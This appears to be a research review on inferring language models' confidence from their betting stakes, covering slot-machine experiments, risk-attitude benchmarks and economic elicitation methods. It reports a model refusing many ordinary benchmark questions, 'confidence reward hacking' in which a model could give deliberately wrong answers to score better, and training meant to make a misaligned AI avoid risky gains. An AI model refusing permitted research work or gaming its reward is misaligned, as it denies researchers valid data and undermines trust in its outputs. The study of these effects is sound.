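All six models went broke more often when they chose their own stakes. For Llama, the share of games ending in bankruptcy rose from 0.4% to 72%. Stating both the win rate and the payout helped only a little. Among prompts with three added instructions or facts, the bankruptcy rate was 28% when the additions included both numbers and 36% otherwise. In a separate run, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately had the highest expected value. Llama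 still went broke in 47% of games, down from 82%. Those bets are therefore weak evidence that Llama thought it had an edge.

### Stakes after a loss

When the models chose their own stakes, the share of their balance they bet rose by 58% after a loss and by 28% after a win. With fixed $10 bets, it rose by 10% after a loss because the balance had shrunk. The table shows how such changes affect the probability inferred from the bets of a model that starts by staking $20 of its $100.

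| Situation | Stake | Stake fraction | Kelly-implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $20 of $100 | 20% | 0.47 |
| After a loss, same dollar stake | $20 of $80 | 25% | 0.50 |
| After a loss, share up by 58% | $25 of $80 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| After a win, same dollar stake | $20 of $140 | 14.3% | 0.43 |
| After a win, share up by 28% | $36 of $140 | 25.6% | 0.50 |

The machine pays out 30% of the time in every row. Even if the model bets $20 every time, the probability inferred from its bet changes because its balance changes.

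The 58% and 28% overstate the average change because Lee and colleagues counted every fall in the share as zero. Stakes that rose and fell with no overall growth would therefore also show a rise. The comparison with fixed bets is still informative.

In games where the prompt didn't state the odds, the models could have been learning about the machine as they played. A win is a reason to raise the estimated chance of winning, so a larger stake after a win could reflect a real change of belief. A loss is a reason to lower that estimate, so learning would make stakes smaller after a loss.

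A model might also come to believe, mistakenly, that a win is due. Lee and colleagues searched the models' explanations for phrases about recovering losses and about patterns. When models could choose their stakes, phrases about recovering losses became more common in five of the six models, while phrases about patterns became more common in four and less common in two. A wish to recover losses fits these results better than a belief that the odds have improved, although a model's explanation may not give its real reason.

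### Goals, limits and second chances

Some prompts told the model to set its own target balance. Lee and colleagues tested this most carefully in a second game, where each round offered three losing gambles and a safe exit. Asking for a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% of games to 36%. It also led models to choose the riskiest gamble more often, though that gamble had the same expected loss as the least risky one. Telling the models to maximise their reward had no clear effect on bankruptcy in this game. The targets didn't work as stopping points, because models openly raised them during play in 25% to 37% of games.

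In a small test of single decisions on the slot machine, prompts that asked for a target raised Gemma 2 9B's average stake from 5% of its balance to 22%. Those stakes imply win probabilities of 0.37 and 0.48. A target gives a bettor a reason to gamble that has nothing to do with its chances of winning.

Models that could choose their stakes could also bet more, so Lee and colleagues ran a control in which one version fixed every bet at a set amount and the other let the model bet anything up to that amount. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the models chose, even though they bet less per round. With a maximum of $70, GPT-4.1 mini chose bets of $26 on average and went broke in 56% of games, compared with 2% when every bet had to be $70. But it declined to play at all in about a third of the games with fixed $70 bets, so much of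 the gap comes from whether the model keeps playing.

A further experiment with Llama separated the freedom to choose a stake from the freedom to change it.

| Rule | Average bet | Bet again after the first loss | Went broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | $68 | 18% | 2% |
| Llama picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | $37 | 45% | 5% |
| Llama picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | $31 | 100% | 85% |
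| Llama picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | $31 | 100% | 80% |

Llama went bankrupt much more often when it could revise its stake, although its average bet was slightly smaller. A model that stops after its first loss is read as putting its chance of winning at one third or less, while one that bets again is read as putting it higher. Llama stopped after a first loss 82% of the time when it couldn't revise its stake, but always bet again when it could. The rules therefore changed both how much Llama bet and whether it seemed to think the machine was worth playing.

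### Changing the stake from inside the model

Lee and colleagues also changed stakes without changing the prompt, by editing activations, the lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. For Gemma and Llama, they took the difference between the model's average activations when it bet boldly, given its balance and the stage of the game, and when it bet cautiously. This difference is a direction that researchers can add to the activations, or remove from them, while the model decides.

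Adding the direction raised both models' stakes more than adding random directions of the same size did. Removing it cut Gemma's average stake from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Llama's reading fell from 0.47 to 0.44, even though the prompts were identical.

The edits show that something inside these models affects how much they bet, but they don't identify it. It could be confidence, a taste for risk or just a tendency to write larger numbers. If the researchers had also asked the models for the chance of winning during the edits, they could have seen whether the stated probability changed with the stake.

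Adding a second direction, built to predict stakes from the activations, didn't change the bets. So a direction that predicts a model's stakes doesn't necessarily cause them.

### Rich and poor bettors

Changing a model's persona can affect its stakes more than a win or a loss does. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. All three machines paid even money. One paid out half the time, another paid out 35% of the time, and the last started at 40% and became more likely to pay out after each loss. Dubedy didn't tell the model any of this. The model could stop at any point and played at most 50 rounds.

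| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average stake | Share of starting balance | Kelly-implied probability | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth, avoid unnecessary risk | $9.64 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Steady growth while managing risk | $22.48 | 4.5% | 0.52 | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks | $6.74 | 13.5% | 0.57 | 37.4 |

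All three personas played the same machines, but someone who saw only the stakes might conclude that the poor persona had found a better one.

The rich persona's average is so low because it includes rounds in which the model stopped. The model placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions, averaging about $100, or 1% of its balance, and usually left without playing. If the prompt hadn't told it to avoid risk, an observer could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the model thought the machines were unfavourable.

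Dubedy tested a single model and prompted it to be cautious or take risks, so it isn't surprising that it did. The personas' balances also differed by a factor of 200. Giving a poor persona $10,000, or a rich one $50, would have shown whether the money or the description mattered more. The averages cover whole sessions, in which the model received the results of many more spins as the poor persona than as the rich one. Comparing first bets would be fairer, since the model has no information about the machine before the first spin.

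One change in Dubedy's data may reflect belief. The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and $25 after losses. The model didn't know the odds, so a run of wins was evidence that the machine paid well, as in Ferguson's example of an unknown bias. Dubedy instead interprets the larger bets as the fallacy of trusting a hot streak.

### How cautious are current models?

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk attitudes of nine mostly recent models. The models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. The researchers varied the sure amount to find where each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. This switching point is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model treats as equal in value to the gamble.

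A model that is indifferent to risk values a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing the same as a sure 10 tokens, so its certainty equivalent is 10. The measured value is about 9.5 because the sure amounts were whole numbers. In a comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.6 and GPT-5.6's was 9.5. Most of the other recent models were also close to indifferent. The older models also usually calculated the expected value correctly, but they more often chose against it because of details in the scenario.

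This trend would make stakes harder to interpret, because a risk-neutral bettor stakes everything or nothing at even odds. If GPT-5.6 sized its bets the way it chose between gambles and sure amounts, we could tell from its stakes only whether it gave each answer more than a 50% chance of being right.

But when the researchers used dollars and raised the amounts, the same models became more cautious. These gambles paid either half or one and a half times their average value. A Kelly bettor with no other money would accept a sure amount 13% below the average instead of the gamble, because the square root of 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.87. The table converts each model's discount into the risk aversion coefficient g that would produce it, and shows what a 20% stake at even odds would mean for a bettor with that coefficient. The conversions are approximate and assume no money outside the game.

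| Model | Discount, average value $10 | Discount, average value $10 million | g, from small to large amounts | Credence behind a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 to 0.6 | undefined at g = 0; 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 to 1.9 | 0.58 to 0.68 |

A researcher who measured Sonnet's caution with $10 gambles and then let it bet millions would underestimate its credence by about ten percentage points. Outside wealth would change the conversions. For example, a Kelly bettor with about $6 million elsewhere would also accept GPT-5.6's 8% discount.

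Some models value the same gamble differently depending on who receives the winnings. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble was 9.1 when it played for itself, 9.5 for another AI and 8.0 for a person. Kimi K3's fell from 9.6 for itself to 7.8 for a person. GPT-5.6 gave the same answer regardless of who received the winnings, so a persona effect like the one Dubedy found in GPT-4.1 might be much weaker in its successors.

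In realistic scenarios, most models still behaved as if only the expected value mattered. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in 6 of the 13 scenarios. When it was offered a gamble that would, on average, let it make more decisions without human review, it chose the option with less autonomy and explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly cautious only when investing a pension fund. A researcher could therefore get all three to bet less by describing a bet as managing someone's savings, without changing what they believe about the bet.

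The newer Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't be compared because so many requests led to refusals, including every question about its own tokens. The refusal rate depended heavily on the order of the options. In the scenario about autonomy, 89% of requests led to a refusal when the gamble came first, compared with 1% when the sure option came first. A refusal shouldn't count as a stake of zero, since it gives no information about the model's view of the odds.

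### Does a risk attitude carry over to other tasks?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's attitude to risk affects how boldly it acts, even when the perceived risk is the same. Six models flew a simulated drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. In each task they first rated the risk and then chose how boldly to act, so the researchers could compare models at the same level of perceived risk. Five of the six stayed in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, across the three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

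To convert a stake into a credence, a researcher has to know how strongly a model's choices respond when its beliefs change, as well as how the models rank in boldness. Sun and colleagues found that the strength of this response varied from task to task. Their result supports saying that one model usually bets more boldly than another, but not applying a fixed correction to either model's stakes.

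*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing a six-player table game had distinct styles, from cautious to aggressive, and mostly kept them when they played against different models. But the gap between the most cautious and the most aggressive models widened in these mixed games, and models differed in how they reacted to rising pressure.

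Researchers can deliberately change a model's attitude to risk with a prompt. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 on a standard questionnaire about financial risk, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The score rose to 45 with an aggressive prompt and fell to 16 with a cautious one. The researchers also tried to describe models' choices between lotteries with a wide range of utility functions. The best one predicted 94% of new choices by one Llama model but only 60% of those by a small reasoning model, where guessing would get about half right. If no utility function describes a model's choices, a researcher has no reliable way to correct its stakes for its attitude to risk.

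Training can change a model's attitude to risk more permanently, but perhaps only for certain kinds of question. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four open models to match a written description of a risk-averse character. The aim was to make a misaligned AI prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt at gaining far more. They compared this with earlier methods that trained models directly on examples of cautious choices from a menu of options. When asked instead how much of a budget to put on a gamble, models trained on those examples often committed all of it. Anyone who interpreted those models' stakes using their caution on menu questions would have been badly wrong.

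The Gemma models were trained to have constant absolute risk aversion, under which the best stake doesn't depend on the bankroll. Their caution carried over strongly to gambles over computing time, but less so to gambles over lives saved or another person's money. The larger model was also too cautious on every question designed to check its exact degree of risk aversion.

### Does invented money give a model a reason to bet well?

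Telling a model that its winnings will be used for something can change its stakes even when the odds stay the same. None of the models in these experiments could spend what they won. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need money to keep running and usually can't buy anything with it. Its training data also contains many human experiments about money, so its choices over dollars may copy human attitudes. The researchers used tokens partly to avoid this, then told the models that their tokens would determine something, such as extra computing power for an AI or dollars for a person. In nearly every case where this made a reliable difference, the model became more cautious.

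A model may not try harder for a reward, even one it consistently chooses over others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or numbers of lives saved, and found consistent preferences. The models then did writing tasks in which the best entry would supposedly bring about an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time.

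Choosing a stake may differ from writing an essay because a bet is a choice between possible outcomes, and the models in Zhou and Ackerman chose consistently when asked which outcome they preferred. A model could therefore choose its stakes sensibly without wanting coins, just as a person can play a board game well without wanting the paper money. But working out a good stake also takes effort, and the promise of more coins may not make a model try harder.

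If coins don't motivate a model, its reason to bet carefully has to come from its instructions and its idea of how the bettor in the prompt would behave. This would explain why descriptions and goals change its stakes so easily. In Lee and colleagues' slot machine game, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that stopping at once was the best choice cut its bankruptcies from 32% of games to 2%, although the invented dollars were worth the same as before.

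## How can a probability be recovered without assuming how the model treats risk?

A prompt that makes a model bet more boldly on its own answers will probably also make it bet more boldly on gambles whose odds it knows. A researcher can therefore use the model's stakes on those gambles to interpret its stakes on its answers. If the model stakes a third of its coins on a gamble with an 80% chance of winning, a stake of a third on one of its own answers suggests a credence of 80%.

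### Correcting stakes with known gambles

Economists developed this idea for reported probabilities. In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) showed 21 people series of coin tosses and asked them to judge how likely it was that the coin tended to repeat its last result. They paid people by a quadratic scoring rule, which deducts the squared error of a report. The same people then made nine choices from a menu of 21 gambles that had the same payoffs as possible reports, but with known chances ranging from 10% to 90%. If someone picked the gamble matching a 70% report when the chance was 80%, Sonnemans and Offerman would read that person's 70% reports as 80%. They drew a curve through each person's nine choices and used it to correct all of that person's reports, without assuming a utility function. The correction works whether caution or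 an uneven weighting of probabilities distorted the reports. *A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to people who treat unknown chances differently from known ones.

The same correction works for stakes. Suppose a model stakes a third of its bankroll at even odds on a gamble with a stated 80% chance of winning. The Kelly-implied probability is 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, but the real odds are 4 to 1. For a bettor with constant relative risk aversion g, the real odds are the Kelly-implied odds to the power g, so g is 2 for this model. If the model stakes 20% at even odds on one of its answers, the Kelly-implied odds are 1.5 to 1. Squaring them gives 2.25 to 1, so its credence is about 0.69 rather than the Kelly-implied 0.60.

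A single gamble with a known probability is enough only if the researcher has picked the right kind of utility function. A bettor with logarithmic utility that counts losses double would also stake a third of its bankroll when the probability is 80%, but a 20% stake from that bettor implies a probability of 75%. The researcher can distinguish the two bettors by offering more gambles with known probabilities.

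| Known chance of winning | Stake with risk aversion g = 2 | Stake of a log bettor that counts losses double |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 65% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 70% | 20.9% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 63.6% |

If the table has enough rows, the researcher doesn't need a formula. In the middle column, a 20% stake falls between the stakes for 65% and 70%, and a straight line between those two points gives a probability of 69%.

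The last column also shows where the method fails. The loss-averse bettor stakes nothing at either 60% or 65%, so a stake of zero can't distinguish them. People do something similar when they report probabilities. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) says that the 93 participants in the 2009 study reported exactly one half 15.3% of the time, when the right share was 5%. Offering another price helps. At even odds, the loss-averse bettor stakes nothing between 33% and 67%, but at a price of 0.40 that range moves to between 25% and 57%, so the bettor would place a positive stake at 60% or 65%.

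Correction cannot help if the model is indifferent to risk and stakes everything on any favourable gamble, as several recent models might. It also cannot help if the model stakes less as the known chance rises. Sonnemans and Offerman had to leave out three of their 21 participants for choices of this kind.

For the others, the correction changed reports by only 3.6 percentage points on average. The quadratic rule is proper for people who are indifferent to risk, and small payments make most people nearly indifferent. Small payments don't help in the same way with stakes, because at even odds a stake is uninformative if the bettor is indifferent to risk. A researcher who kept the amounts small to avoid caution would also lose the information in the stakes.

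The correction also assumes that the model treats its own credence like a probability stated in the prompt. Many people don't, and prefer a known 60% chance to an event they judge to be 60% likely. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. If a model has a credence of 0.75 but bets as if it were 0.69, the corrected reading will be 0.69. In the card experiment described earlier, students' caution with known probabilities didn't predict their caution with decks they had to judge for themselves. A language model might use different procedures for the two, calculating a Kelly stake when the prompt contains a percentage and picking a round number when it doesn't. Making the known gambles look more like the real questions should reduce this problem, for example by having the model bet on an answer drawn at random from 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

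### Matching a bet to a lottery

A different approach makes the attitude to risk irrelevant. The researcher offers the model two ways to win the same prize:

- 20 coins if its answer is right, or
- 20 coins with a known chance of, say, 60%.

The model chooses between betting on its own answer and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As in Dienes and Seth's card experiment, the prize is the same either way, so a cautious model and a bold one should both choose whichever option they consider more likely to win. The researcher varies the lottery's chance of winning from 1% to 100%, and the chance at which the model switches from its answer to the lottery is its credence in that answer.

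*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents this as a list of 100 choices. A random draw selects one row, and the participant receives whatever they chose in it. Suppose a model's credence is 0.69 but it claims to switch at 0.60. If the draw selects the row for 65%, the model gets a 65% chance of the prize when it could have had 69%. If it claims 0.80 and the draw selects 75%, it gets 69% when it could have had 75%. The same happens in every row between the real and claimed switching points. The other rows are unaffected, so a false claim can lower the model's chance of winning but never raise it. In 2009, the economist Edi Karni analysed a version in which the participant reports a probability and a random number decides whether they get the bet or the lottery.

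To show that people report their switching point honestly, Healy only has to assume that they don't choose an option that is worse in some rows and better in none. They don't have to maximise expected utility. The method also requires that someone can check whether the answer is right.

The incentive to be accurate is weak, however. If the model reports q when its credence is p, its chance of winning the prize is

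qp + (1 - q)(1 + q)/2.

The first term covers draws below q, where the model gets the bet on its answer. The second covers draws above q, where the model gets a lottery with an average chance of (1 + q)/2. The best report is q = p, and any other report lowers the chance of winning by (p - q)²/2. Reporting 0.60 when p is 0.69 lowers it by only 0.4 percentage points.

Brown and Healy found in 2018 that people chose less truthfully when all the rows were on one screen than when each row had its own screen, in random order. Showing rows separately is impractical with people, but a researcher can easily ask a model about each row in a fresh conversation. Halving the range with each question would locate the switching point among 100 rows in seven questions. Because a model's choices vary at random, though, it is safer to ask about each row near the switching point many times and find the chance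 of winning at which the model picks the lottery half the time.

Ambiguity aversion lowers the switching point, just as it lowers the stake. A second list that pays the prize if the answer is wrong can check for this. The two switching points should add up to 100%. If they add up to less, such as 88%, the model seems to choose known chances over its own judgement.

That check doesn't reveal an outside interest in the answer, which is the objection that Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler raised in their 1988 paper on separating probabilities from utilities. Recall the log bettor with 1,000 coins and a credence of 0.6 who gets a bonus of 200 coins if its answer is right. Extra coins are worth less to this bettor when it has the bonus, so a prize for being right is worth less to it than a prize that may also arrive when it is wrong. For a small prize, its switching point is

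(0.6/1,200)/(0.6/1,200 + 0.4/1,000) = 0.56,

the same figure that Kelly's formula gave for its stake. The switching point for the answer being wrong is 0.44, so the two add up to 100% and nothing looks amiss. The remedy is to remove the interest itself, for instance by not promising any reward for correct answers.

### Varying the payout instead of the chance

A superficially similar method keeps the event and changes the prize. In kosti, in *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, models chose between two bets on a fair die with 1,024 sides. Bet A paid 50 if the die landed on a prime number, and Bet B paid x if it didn't. If a model switches between the bets at x, and it cares only about expected winnings, then

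50p = (1 - p)x, so p = x/(50 + x).

There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the right probability is 16.8% and the right switching point is a payout of about 10.

The prompt told the models to maximise expected winnings and to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose the primes until the implied probability was about 0.0001, when Bet B paid only about 0.005. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 erred in the other direction. Yet when kosti asked the models for the probability directly, again without reasoning, they all came close. The switching points therefore reflect how the models choose between bets more than what they know about prime numbers. Sonnet was evidently choosing the more likely outcome almost regardless of the prize.

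Even a model that chose consistently could give a misleading probability here, because the two prizes differ. Suppose the model assigns primes a probability of 16.8%, but its utility is the square root of its winnings. It would switch at a payout of about 2, and the formula would give 4%. Comparing a prize of 50 on primes with a lottery for the same prize would give 16.8%.

### Scores paid in chances of winning

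Scoring rules can also avoid the problem of risk attitudes if they pay in chances of a prize instead of coins. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, give a participant a fixed prize if the error of their report is smaller than a random number. With squared errors and a random number between 0 and 1, a report of q wins the prize with probability

- 1 - (1 - q)² if the answer is right,
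- 1 - q² if it is wrong.

A model with a credence of 0.8 that reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of the prize if it is right and a 36% chance if it is wrong, for an overall chance of 84%. If it reports 0.7 instead, those chances are 91% and 51%, for an overall chance of 83%. Since there is only one prize, any participant does best by maximising the chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk.

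Sandroni and Shmaya state the general principle of making the chance of receiving the larger of two rewards proportional to a proper score. This works only for scores with upper and lower limits, because a chance must be between 0% and 100%. The logarithmic score behind Kelly betting has no lower limit, so a researcher would have to cut it off at some minimum before converting it to a chance.

The participant must also combine the two chances correctly, and people often don't. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn and asked them to report that chance back. When the screen displayed the chance of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 20.6% when the instructions said only that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. With the display, false reports tended to be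 closer to 50% than the true chance was, and students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who made them.

This may be because, in the example above, moving the report from 0.8 to 0.7 loses 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, which looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. A calculator that combined the probabilities cut false reports to 32.5%, though the drop could be due to chance.

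Other researchers have had better results. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, describes an experiment with John Kagel in which 97% of people paid by a binarised score correctly reported a 60% chance and 85% correctly reported a 50% chance. Healy also couldn't reproduce the pattern found by Danz and colleagues in an online study, and suspects that details of their display caused it, such as a slider that made exact answers harder to enter. Most people still told the truth when Healy tried a linear rule that rewards reporting 0 or 100.

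That last result raises the question of whether the incentives made the reports honest. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which binarised scores and matching lotteries didn't always produce better data than simply asking. In a second experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman, people paid a flat fee worked as hard and judged as well as people paid by a quadratic score.

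A language model can do the arithmetic that confused the students, but the prize may not act as an incentive for it. If it doesn't, a binarised score gives the model no more incentive to be accurate than simply asking it to be. Matching lotteries depend less on that incentive, since the model only has to pick the better of two options for someone who wants the prize.

### Fitting stakes to results

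A researcher who only wants to know how often the model is right can skip its beliefs and its attitude to risk. The steps are:

1. Collect a large number of settled bets, all made under the same rules.
2. Fit a curve from the stake fraction to the share of answers that were right.
3. Check the curve on bets that played no part in fitting it.
4. Use it to read new stakes.

The logistic regression described earlier is one such curve. If a straight line in log-odds fits badly, the researcher can require only that the hit rate never falls as the stake rises. Suppose answers are right 60% of the time at stakes up to 10%, 56% at stakes from 10% to 20%, and 75% above that, with 100 bets in each group. The hit rate falls from the first group to the second, so the fit combines them and gives both 58%.

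Such a curve can be well calibrated without showing the model's credence. It also needs a lot of bets, because a hit rate of 75% in a group of 100 could easily be eight points too high or too low.

The curve stops applying when the relationship between stakes and results changes, which can happen even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model stakes 200 of its 1,000 coins on each mathematics or law question, and gets 90% of the mathematics questions and 60% of the law questions right. On an even mix of the two, a 200-coin stake corresponds to a 75% chance of being right. If users then ask only about law, it corresponds to 60%. The old curve could also be invalidated by a new version of the model, a different bankroll, a changed prompt, a new stake limit, or training that rewards the model for its winnings.

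A predictor fitted on one set of questions can be much less accurate on others. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to predict whether another model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, its probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by 7 percentage points on average. On six other sets of questions, the average difference was 24 points. That predictor read the questions and answers in full, whereas a curve fitted to stakes uses only a single number, the size of the stake, so there is little reason to expect the curve to be more accurate on new kinds of questions.

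### Asking for the probability

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability, and training can make the reply more accurate. Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give an answer and a confidence q. The reward was

1 - (q - 1)² for a right answer,

-q² for a wrong one.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best report is q = p, which gives an average reward of p². This reward rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

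Not every proper scoring rule has that second property. Suppose the reward is one point for a right answer plus the logarithmic score. A model that is 60% sure of its answer and says so earns 0.6 - 0.673, or about -0.07, on average. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence close to zero, which earns about zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it occurs in training on real question sets. A quadratic penalty removes this incentive as long as the penalty for a confident wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a right one.

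After ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, Qwen's stated confidence on HotpotQA differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the combined reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was only slightly lower (62%, compared with 63% after ordinary training). On other sets of questions, the gap fell from 46 points to 21, which is still large.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusted models directly with a quadratic penalty on the confidence they were about to state. Across five sets of questions, the average error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 28 points to 11, but Qwen's fell only from 38 to 29. Both are small models from 2024. At the 2026 World Cup, much stronger models stated probabilities nearly as accurate as the betting market's without special training for the task, although they could look up the odds.

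If a model already states a good probability, a stake has to add something to be worth collecting. A regression can test this:

log-odds of being right = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability + c × log-odds of the Kelly-implied probability.

If c is close to zero, the stake adds little or nothing to what the stated probability reveals about whether the answer is right. The researcher should first ask for the probability several times and average the replies. Otherwise the stake may seem to add information only because it is a second noisy measurement of the same probability. In the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability predicted decisions nearly as well as all the other answers combined, which leaves little for a stake to add.

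Stakes are still useful when we can't ask the model for its probabilities, as with the trading records of an agent that no longer runs. They can also show that a model has learned to state modest probabilities but doesn't act on them.

### A betting experiment that could work

None of the language-model experiments described so far lets a researcher convert even-odds stakes into credences with any confidence. An experiment that did would need the following steps.

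1. **Start every measurement from the same reasoning.** The model answers a question and explains its answer. The researcher then copies the conversation. In one copy the model chooses a stake, in another it compares a bet with lotteries, and in a third it states a probability. Each is repeated several times.
2. **Offer one bet at a time.** The model has a fresh 1,000 coins and can stake any number of them on either side at even odds, with no minimum and no lower limit on the final balance other than zero.
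3. **Let only one bet count.** The prompt explains that a random draw will select one bet at the end and that the model keeps only the coins from that bet. This prevents the fresh bankrolls from other questions from acting as outside wealth.
4. **Mix in known gambles.** They should cover chances from 5% to 95% and look as much like the real questions as possible.
5. **Test the correction on known gambles first.** The researcher fits the curve from stakes to chances on half of them and uses it to recover the chances in the other half. If this fails, there is no point in applying the curve to real questions.
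6. **Vary the bankroll and the price.** The same answer should come up with different bankrolls and at prices other than 0.50, with known gambles at each setting.

The table shows the results the last step would give for a model with a risk aversion coefficient of 2 and a credence of 0.69. For comparison, the final column shows the same correction applied to a model that stakes 200 coins whatever the terms of the bet.

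| Price | Bankroll | Stake of the consistent model | Kelly-implied probability | Corrected probability | Corrected probability if the stake is always 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 251 | 55% | 69% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 200 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 119 | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 69% | 54% |

At even odds with 1,000 coins, the two models look identical. The other rows distinguish them, because only the consistent model's stakes imply the same probability in every row. In practice the readings would vary, so the researcher should compare how much they vary across settings with how much they vary when the model repeats the same bet. The researcher should also make the prices look arbitrary, for example by drawing them at random where the model can see, so that the model doesn't take them as evidence about the answer.

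A model could pass this test and still have a credence different from the one recovered. If its credence is 0.75 but it always bets on its own judgement as if that credence were 0.69, every setting and the lotteries will give 0.69, while the model might state 0.75. The researcher could then have it choose between lotteries and a bet that the answer is wrong. A switching point of 0.31 would suggest that the model acts on a credence of 0.69 and overstates it when asked. A clearly lower switching point, such as 0.19, would suggest that it believes the 0.75 and dislikes betting on its own judgement.
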